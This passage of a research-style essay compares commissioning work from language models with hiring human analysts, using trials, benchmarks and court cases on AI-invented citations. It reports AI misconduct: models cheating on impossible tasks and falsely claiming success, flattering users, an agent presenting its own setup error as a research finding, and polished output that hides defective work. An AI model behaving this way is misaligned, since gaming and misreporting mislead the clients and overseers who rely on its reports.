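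Unlike the client in the sketch, the clients in this experiment knew what they wanted and had a way to measure it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about judgements that no test can score, such as whether all the evidence together shows that a new AI system is safe. They argue that if developers train agents to win reviewers' approval, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. In most fields later work exposes such mistakes, but people might discover a mistake in a safety assessment only after releasing a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues expect research done by AI to contain more hidden errors than research done by humans, which is plausible, but they have not yet measured this.

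### A proof and a business strategy

At one end of this range, a client who knows little mathematics wants a proof in a form that a computer can check. The client does not need to recognise a good mathematician, and can safely try again, because the checking program rejects bad proofs no matter who wrote them.

A client can still get the brief wrong. Most users of Lean, a popular proof-checking language, rely on a library that defines any number divided by zero as zero. A client who doesn't know this may get a valid proof of something slightly different from what they meant. Checking that the formal statement matches the client's intent takes some expertise, though much less than finding the proof.

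In the other job, the owner of the food company asks whether to enter the Polish market. The owner will learn the result in two years, but if the advice is to stay out, may never learn whether it was right. Carlsmith mentions business strategy as work that people can judge by how much money it makes, but only slowly and from few examples.

Outcomes only slowly show an owner whether an adviser is good. Suppose a good adviser is right 70% of the time and a poor one 50%, and the owner initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be either. One good outcome raises the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 58%. Five good outcomes in a row would raise it to 84%, but if the owner makes one such decision every two years, that takes ten years, and the developer will have replaced the model many times by then.

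Wentworth's argument is strong here, and it applies almost as much to human strategists. An experienced analyst does have an advantage over a model released this spring, because some of her earlier clients already know how her advice turned out.

But the owner can test a model in a way that no freelancer would accept. The owner could turn off the model's web search and, in one afternoon, get its advice on 50 companies that entered new markets and whose results came in after its training data ended. The owner could then count how often the advice was right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test using finished research projects. Testing the model on past market entries would be a fair amount of work for a small company, and success on other companies' decisions would be only a rough guide to how well the model would advise the owner.

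### How a model compares with an analyst

Most jobs lie between the proof and the strategy, so the choice between a model and a freelance analyst also depends on how each works.

| | Freelance analyst | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Usually asks some before quoting a price | May ask few unless the client tells it to |
| Refusing | Can turn down a job she cannot do | Often attempts a job that is beyond it |
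| Knowing the client's situation | Picks it up from calls and earlier jobs | Has only the brief and any files or saved notes the client provides |
| Reputation | Bad work can cost her future clients | One bad report hardly affects the provider |
| Second attempt | Takes days and may cost another fee | Takes minutes and costs little |
| Second opinion | Another analyst has partly different blind spots | Another copy is likely to share its blind spots |
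| Change over time | Mostly gradual | Sudden when the provider releases a new version |

The expert in the sketch at least explained that the job was impossible, which models have not always done. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both developers have since released newer models, and most clients ask for things that are possible. But clients who don't know what is possible are the most likely to make an impossible request and the least likely to notice a false report of success.

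Models also tend to encourage people. *Flatter Me*, a newsletter from Misaligned bits, quotes a 2026 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models endorsed users' actions, on average, 49% more often than humans did. An owner who says they are excited about Poland may therefore get a rosier answer from a model than from a disinterested person. But a consultant who hopes for a second contract has a reason to please the owner, so the gap between a model and a paid adviser may be smaller.

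Shared blind spots matter when the owner wants a second opinion. Suppose each adviser is wrong 10% of the time, and the owner asks three and follows the majority. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time if the three make mistakes independently, but 10% of the time if they are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes. The copies' agreement also makes the owner more confident for no good reason. The real gap is probably smaller, because a model's answers vary between attempts, and human analysts share some mistakes because they read the same trade magazines. A model from a different developer should give a more independent opinion than a second copy.

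The model is the better choice when the owner can check the work quickly and a bad attempt would do little harm. For example, it could translate the labels of 300 Polish products in a few minutes, and a Polish-speaking friend could quickly check 20 of them. The model is also the better choice when the company cannot afford an analyst, provided the owner does not treat its draft as finished research.

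A language model can even reduce the ignorance that worries Wentworth. The owner can spend an evening asking it basic questions about Polish supermarkets, which would be expensive to ask an analyst, and then ask it what a good brief should contain. Its answer might well include the question "Can you deliver only chilled goods?" Doing this first will also make the owner a better client for the analyst.

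### Who pays for bad work?

When a model's work turns out badly, the loss usually falls on whoever used the model or on that person's clients. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket, and the airline refused to pay.

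Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal treated the chatbot's answers like any other information on the company's website, and under that reasoning a business would find it hard to avoid responsibility by blaming its software. The decision does not bind other courts, however, and the tribunal did not establish what technology the chatbot used.

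A contractor who uses a model can be responsible in much the same way. The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises people on unemployment benefits. After the report came out in 2025, the academic Chris Rudge found that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

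The government could ask for a refund, which it could not have done if its own staff had used the model. But the refund was only partial, and the government had already accepted and published the report. It took somebody with expert knowledge to notice the problem, which is consistent with Wentworth's argument.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty after lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal data company Vaquill.

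Most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill counted 587 that involve lawyers: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026, plus one without a date. Many ended in a warning. Only 158 include a sum of money, which in some cases is the other side's legal fees. The median is $3,000 and the maximum is about $110,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

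Clients can lose too. Charlotin's database includes briefs that judges threw out and an arbitrator's award in Quebec that a court annulled because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

The model's developer did not pay in any of these cases. Providers' terms generally warn users that answers may be wrong and limit the provider's liability. If the owner uses a model directly and loses money in Poland, he or she will probably bear the whole loss. If the owner hires an analyst who uses the same model, the analyst is answerable for the report, and her fee is partly for that.

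### Does liability make people check more?

The lessons of outsourcing probably apply to some extent, but sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations. When the *Mata* case made headlines in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the story would spread widely and that other professionals would learn from it to be careful. He later called this naive (Willison, 2025).

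The rising number of cases does not prove that sanctions have no effect. Far more lawyers now use AI, and judges and opponents look harder for its mistakes. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers prepare with AI, so nobody can say whether the share with invented citations has risen or fallen.

Some individual cases are more revealing because the lawyers already knew something was wrong. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Seven quotations in the brief either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them, and the judge fined the lawyer $1,000.

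Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another lawyer, who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's committee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Like the lawyer who turned back to Claude, he seems to have wanted to avoid the tedious work of opening the original rulings.

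The fines alone may be too small to change this. Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes three hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour, so checking costs $900. If a $3,000 fine were the only risk, checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of a fine were above 30%, and for most briefs the chance seems much lower. A lawyer also risks losing the case, suspension and public embarrassment, so checking is still sensible, but these risks are easy to ignore just before a deadline.

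People who buy a specialised tool still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools gave false information in 17 to 33% of answers, even though the tools search real documents. At the lower rate, if errors were independent, a brief based on ten answers would have an 84% chance of containing at least one error. The tools have probably improved since that research.

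Experiments give better evidence that accountability can help. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students use an imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task. Students who knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer mistakes caused by relying on the aid. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, payment and immediate feedback also led people to reject wrong advice more often. Participants in both experiments knew exactly when their work would be judged, whereas a lawyer may file several bad briefs before anyone notices.

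Liability also works only if people can check the work. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes. The owner of the food company stands to lose far more than $3,000 on a failed launch in Poland, so has a strong reason to check the recommendation, but may not know how.

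## How far do expectations of whole jobs differ from results?

The gap between expectations and results depends on the job and the date. Early in 2025, experienced programmers expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, but it slowed them down. By November 2026, an agent could complete 41% of a set of real freelance projects, up from 2.5% thirteen months earlier. Some careful forecasts of AI progress had also proved far too low by then.

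Most studies of whole jobs cannot show whether people expect too much, because they record only what people expected or only what happened.

### A trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) recorded both expectations and results. The researchers, from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to take part. Each had worked on a large public software project for about five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

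The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| AI researchers' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The study had only 16 programmers, so its estimate is rough. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI, but even a 2% increase is far from the 24% saving the programmers had forecast.

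Doing the tasks hardly changed the programmers' minds. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no times to compare. Most clients lack that comparison too. Even when the study allowed AI, programmers could choose not to use it, so anyone who could tell which tasks it would speed up should have lost little time.

The economists' and AI researchers' predictions were further off than the programmers', although they knew the details of the study and had an incentive to be accurate. Earlier experiments may have misled them. In two of them, AI cut the time for coding exercises by 56% and 21%, but one exercise was to write a very basic web server that had to pass tests the programmers could see. The projects in METR's trial averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them well. An analyst who has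 covered Polish groceries for ten years may likewise gain less from a model than a newcomer.

### What changed within a year

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is clearly different from zero, but METR thinks AI probably saved more time than these results show.

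Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose that, out of 100 equally long tasks, AI saves 10% of the time on 70 and 70% on the other 30. The average saving is 28%, but if programmers submit only the first 70 tasks, the study's estimate will be 10%. METR therefore treats its new results as very weak evidence of how much time AI saves.

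Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task and varying the model. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had AI, so the pilot cannot show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

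### What workers and executives report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but estimated that it had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Both estimates could be right if some of the work done faster has little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might add little to the project.

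The survey recorded beliefs rather than measured output. Respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 for March 2027. The figure for March 2025 is close to what programmers in the first trial believed after finishing. They thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, which is equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast, but they had actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. The two groups differ, and value is not the same as speed, but the similarity is a reason to doubt the later figures too.

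METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Executives expect much smaller gains from AI for their companies than these workers claim for themselves. In February 2026 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected it to increase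 employment by 0.5%. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2029, and the executives' reports about the previous three years were impressions, not measurements.

Where firms do keep records, faster work by some people can mean more work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual programmers were still getting more done, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per programmer and the number of incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. A manager who looked only at the amount of finished code would miss the strain on reviewers. These are growth rates, though, so the problems may still be small if they started from a low level.

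*A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found AI use at work falls short of the industry's claims. This is weaker evidence of what buyers expected, since they may never have believed those claims.

### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with hired contractors. It collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each consisting of a brief, the files the freelancer needed, and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. They took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, though a few long projects raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633.

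An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

| Date | Best agent or model | Projects completed to this standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% (6 of 240) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% (10 of 240) |
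| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% (38 of 240) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% (99 of 240) |

The July result was initially 16.1%. American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's Chinese-language article *AI打工大排行* (2026). Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now gives 15.8%. The November result comes from Anthropic's comparisons, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which also put Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

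Better models explain only part of the rise. The earliest agents had one hour and $30 for each project, and little of the software that designers use. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agents tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the freelancers charged on average. Many attempts cost less than the limit, but a client would also have had to work out which ones were acceptable.

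Scale AI's analysis of early agents' failures found that 45.6% of failed projects had amateurish quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupt or wrongly formatted files. Some videos stopped early, and one house looked different from one view to the next. A client would notice most of these faults immediately.

Faults in newer work can be harder to see. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the bathroom was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. Human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.3%, respectively.

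### How far the freelance results apply

The Remote Labor Index measures performance, but not how far results differed from expectations, because nobody recorded what clients would have expected from the agents.

The human standard is also unusually high. Freelancers chose which past work to sell to the researchers, who then rejected more than half of the 550 projects they collected. By definition, the freelancers' work scores 100%. Other freelancers given the same briefs would surely fail some of them, just as 14% of the jobs on vWorker failed, but the researchers did not test this. The 41.3% therefore measures how often an agent matches a successful professional, not how it compares with the freelancer a client might hire.

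Other features of the test make it easier for agents. The researchers checked that each brief contained enough information to complete the project, so an agent would never face a brief that left out the chilled goods. They also excluded work that required dealing with the client. But the projects lean towards design and media, because evaluators had to judge them on a screen. Even the early agents did fairly well at writing reports and finding data, so the overall score may understate how well an agent would handle the report on oat milk.

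### Why another test gives much higher scores

OpenAI's GDPval test suggests that models can already match professionals in much of their work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares it with the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. The comparison was published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
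|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by experts in 44 occupations | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers |
| Usual output | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Files provided | Only those needed | Only those needed | Many irrelevant ones |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

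In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's, but they aren't asked whether a client would pay for the model's work. A typical task is preparing a customer's quote from a price list. The experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work on 60% of tasks and rated it equal on another 14%, for a total of 74%. Models were much better at documents than at animation, which probably explains a large part of the difference between 4% and 74%.

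The length of a job seems to affect results less than one might expect. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models scored much lower on it than on GDPval, perhaps because they had to find the relevant files among unrelated ones. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were no less likely to succeed on freelance projects that had taken people longer.

Brand and Burnham doubt that a perfect score on any of these tests would mean AI could do a whole job. In all three, a model gets one set of instructions and delivers once, while an employee asks questions, receives feedback and has to know how the company works. If models score highly, they expect professionals to shift to delegating work and checking it. They also note that little is known about how the judges in GDPval decided, so some may have responded to appearance more than a paying customer would.

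Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but that their work on every task would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a finding about the models. However, Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt.

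In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 had just completed 41% of the freelance projects. A client who reads only one of these results could easily expect too much or too little.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers actually handed to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

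| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Many tasks that failed by this measure may still have ended well with some help. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

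OpenAI's figures do not include what the researchers expected when they delegated each task. Researchers could expect a 46% success rate and still have good reason to delegate, depending on how much time they lose when an attempt fails. Suppose ten tasks would each take a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. Doing everything by hand takes 30 hours. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the researcher spends about 21 hours, with 5 going to checking and about 16 to redoing the failures. In this example, delegating saves time whenever the success rate is above one in six.

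This assumes that the check catches every failure and that the agent's work costs nothing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day. Few clients could ignore the cost of failed attempts at that price.

### Forecasts that were too low

People have also badly underestimated AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several tests by mid-2022. The forecasters expected the best model to answer 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems correctly, but it answered 50.3%. On a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress in one area, making image recognition harder to fool.

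In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One result cannot prove that a forecast was unreasonable, but this one fits a pattern of surprisingly rapid progress in mathematics.

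These forecasts concerned exam questions. It is easy to underestimate an agent's success on whole jobs because it can rise suddenly. Suppose a project has ten parts, the client will accept it only if all ten are right, and the agent has the same independent chance of getting each part right.

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 69% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 11% |
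| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If an agent's success rate on each part of a project rose from 69% to about 92%, the share of projects it completed would rise from 2.4% to over 40%, roughly the increase seen on the Remote Labor Index. Real projects are less tidy, but someone who saw only rejected work in 2025 could easily have missed how much the parts were improving.

Progress may also be speeding up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, higher than the earlier trend predicted. Many people base their beliefs on a trend line, though it doesn't directly measure what anyone believes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is also getting harder to measure.

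### Wrong now and right a year later

The programmers in METR's first trial forecast that AI tools would cut their time on tasks by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with the tools. The follow-up's best estimate for ten of the same programmers was a saving of 18%, with a confidence interval that easily includes 24%, so their forecast may have come true within a year. It was still wrong about the tools they had when they made it, and anyone who used it to promise a delivery date that spring would probably have been late.

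The reverse happens to people who learn from a bad experience and never try again. For example, a client might keep believing that the best agent can complete 20% of projects like those in the Remote Labor Index.

| Date | Best result | The client's error |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 17.5 points too high |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 4.2 points too high |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 21.3 points too low |

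A client whose expectations stay the same while models improve can go from overtrust to undertrust. To claim that people are miscalibrated, a researcher therefore has to compare their expectations with results for the same task, from the same model and at the same time. Comparing a survey from 2026 with a trial from 2025 is not enough. As models become more accurate, readers' average confidence may turn out to be about right, but readers who could not tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones in 2024 may still be unable to.

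But the chance that an exaggerated claim may soon be true does not always excuse it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and one that had followed this advice would have had too few, even if AI could replace them later. A forecast with a date is more useful than a promise that AI will succeed eventually, because a dated forecast can be proved wrong.

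Whether current or future model abilities matter depends on the decision. The owner of the food company, who has to have a report by Friday, needs to know what a model can do this week. An analyst deciding whether to spend three years specialising in Polish retail needs a forecast for the end of the decade, which even an accurate test of today's models will not provide.

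## What brings trust into line with performance?

People match their trust to a machine's performance best when they quickly learn whether each piece of work was right. Bad experiences alone correct trust less reliably, because people often don't notice them, and don't always make better decisions even when their trust falls. Clients seldom learn quickly whether the work they commission is right, so they have to arrange trial jobs and checks.

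### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people respond to an algorithm's mistakes. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. They used real applications to predict how business students had ranked among their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither.

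Participants then chose whether their own next ten predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. The model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In three of the four studies that made this comparison, even those who had seen the model beat the human were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results.

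Seeing the model's mistakes lowered participants' average confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 out of 5, but seeing their own mistakes, which were larger, did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

In another of the studies, 1,036 people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had seen its results expected about 15. Seeing the results made people's expectations more realistic, but it made them worse at choosing between the model's forecasts and their own, because the model's average error was still only about half of theirs. An owner who finds three wrong prices in a model's report on Polish oat milk should trust it less, but go back to guessing only if the guesses are more accurate.

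*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that the aversion disappears as the AI's known error gets smaller. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. People can edit almost anything a language model writes, which may be one reason they keep using models they have seen fail.

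### Mistakes by language models

Jones and colleagues compared the effects of mistakes by a language model and by a person. In their fourth persuasion experiment, participants discussed questions with GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the right answer after each discussion. Their adviser argued for the right answer in all or two of the first four discussions, and always disagreed with them in the fifth discussion.

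| Adviser's record | Persuaded by GPT-5 | Persuaded by another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times out of four | 90% | 51% |
| Right two times out of four | 55% | 45% |

Mistakes reduced the model's influence far more than the person's, much as Dietvorst and colleagues would expect. But even with a mixed record, the model was at least as persuasive as the person, so participants did not abandon it for a human. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was human or AI, though 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as AI.

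People can keep trusting a model with a much worse record. In the first experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and participants learned of the mistake every time. It still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. The researchers had picked a fifth question that each participant was unsure about, so many had little reason to defend their own answer.

When Ryser and colleagues asked everyday users how made-up answers had affected their trust in language models, 49% said it had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some of the last group seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. One wrote that they had asked for summaries of many texts and might stop using ChatGPT.

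### When one system's failure affects another's reputation

People also generalize more from an AI's failure than from a person's. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, had participants read news stories about mistakes in government services. In one story, Arkansas wrongly cut a disabled woman's home care hours. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to get it wrong.

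The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person (d = 0.36). Two similar experiments gave almost the same effect, including one with people who worked or had trained in technology. In a later experiment, participants also rated algorithms as more alike than people, and this perceived similarity statistically accounted for most of the difference. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people that the algorithms had little in common.

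Everyone in the first experiments read about a failure, so some of the gap may reflect a lower opinion that people already had of government algorithms. Generalising from a failure is also sometimes right, since copies of the same model share its faults. But a different developer's model, or a program that does something else, need not have the same fault.

### Why failures may not change expectations

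A failure can lower trust only if somebody notices it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people a model's reasoning, some of which contained errors. Those who spotted an error reported much less trust, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people who had seen sound reasoning. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), even participants who knew what the experiment was about missed some errors.

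Many users do not look for errors. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In their own survey, 14% of users were unsure whether they had ever received a made-up answer.

People may also partly notice a problem without acting on it. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, nobody told participants the right answers, but they still rated the always-wrong model as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet the two models persuaded them at almost the same rate on the last question, 89% and 90%.

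Jones and colleagues also note that feedback in ordinary life often comes late or has several possible causes. If the food company's launch in Poland fails, the cause may be a wrong report, ugly packaging or a competitor's price cut. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that when users accept errors partway through a long exchange, those errors are often hard to trace from the final result.

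Even when clients know the model's work was bad, they may blame their own instructions. Suppose a good model fails at 10% of jobs and a poor one at 40%, and a client thinks the model is equally likely to be either. One failure should raise the chance that it is poor from 50% to 80%. But if the client believes that 30% of their briefs are bad enough to make any model fail, the same failure raises the chance to only 61%.

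Sometimes the brief is at fault, as when it leaves out that the company can deliver only chilled goods. There is little direct evidence of how often people wrongly blame themselves. The closest example is in *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), which describes museum visitors using an AI that mistook a spear for a flute and a picture of open-heart surgery for a guitar. Many visitors did not notice such errors, and others began to doubt their own interpretation. An owner who suspects the brief can correct it and run the job again. If the model fails in the same way, the brief was probably not the main problem.

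A new version of a model gives clients another reason to discount past failures. This is reasonable if the developer has fixed the fault, but the version number doesn't show whether that has happened. A client who has kept the briefs that went wrong can check by running them on the new model in an afternoon. The same check is harder with a contractor who claims to have improved, because she is unlikely to redo all her failed jobs for free.

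### Labels that show how confident the AI is

One remedy is to show people how confident the AI is in each answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles.

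The label was accurate on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, showing high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. It showed medium confidence on the other five. The last two rows of the table are percentages converted from the paper's odds, so they are approximate.

| | Accurate labels | Misleading labels |
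|---|---|---|
| Improvement in accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 20 points | 2 points |
| People who were right but changed to a wrong answer after bad advice | 12% | 32% |
| People who were wrong and stayed wrong despite good advice | 35% | 86% |

Misleading labels therefore caused both overtrust and undertrust, and most of the harm came from people ignoring good advice. But no group saw the AI's answers without labels, so the experiment cannot show that accurate labels are better than none. Different puzzles also had different labels, and everyone saw the puzzles in the same order.

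A real model's confidence falls between these extremes because it is usually a fair but imperfect guide to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that putting that confidence into words also helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

Customers may not reward developers for accurate labels. Participants rated the AI's help only slightly more useful when its labels were accurate (2.21 against 2.09 out of 4), but much more useful when its confidence was high rather than low (2.48 against 1.87). A company that adjusted its model to please users could easily end up making it sound too sure.

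### Remedies that reduce all reliance

A remedy can reduce overtrust without improving decisions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions for a client and gets 80 right, and the client alone would be right 40% of the time. The table compares three ways of using the model.

| What the client does | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 80 |
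| Rejects 30% of answers at random | 14 | 24 | 68 |
| Rejects 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 5 | 5 | 83 |

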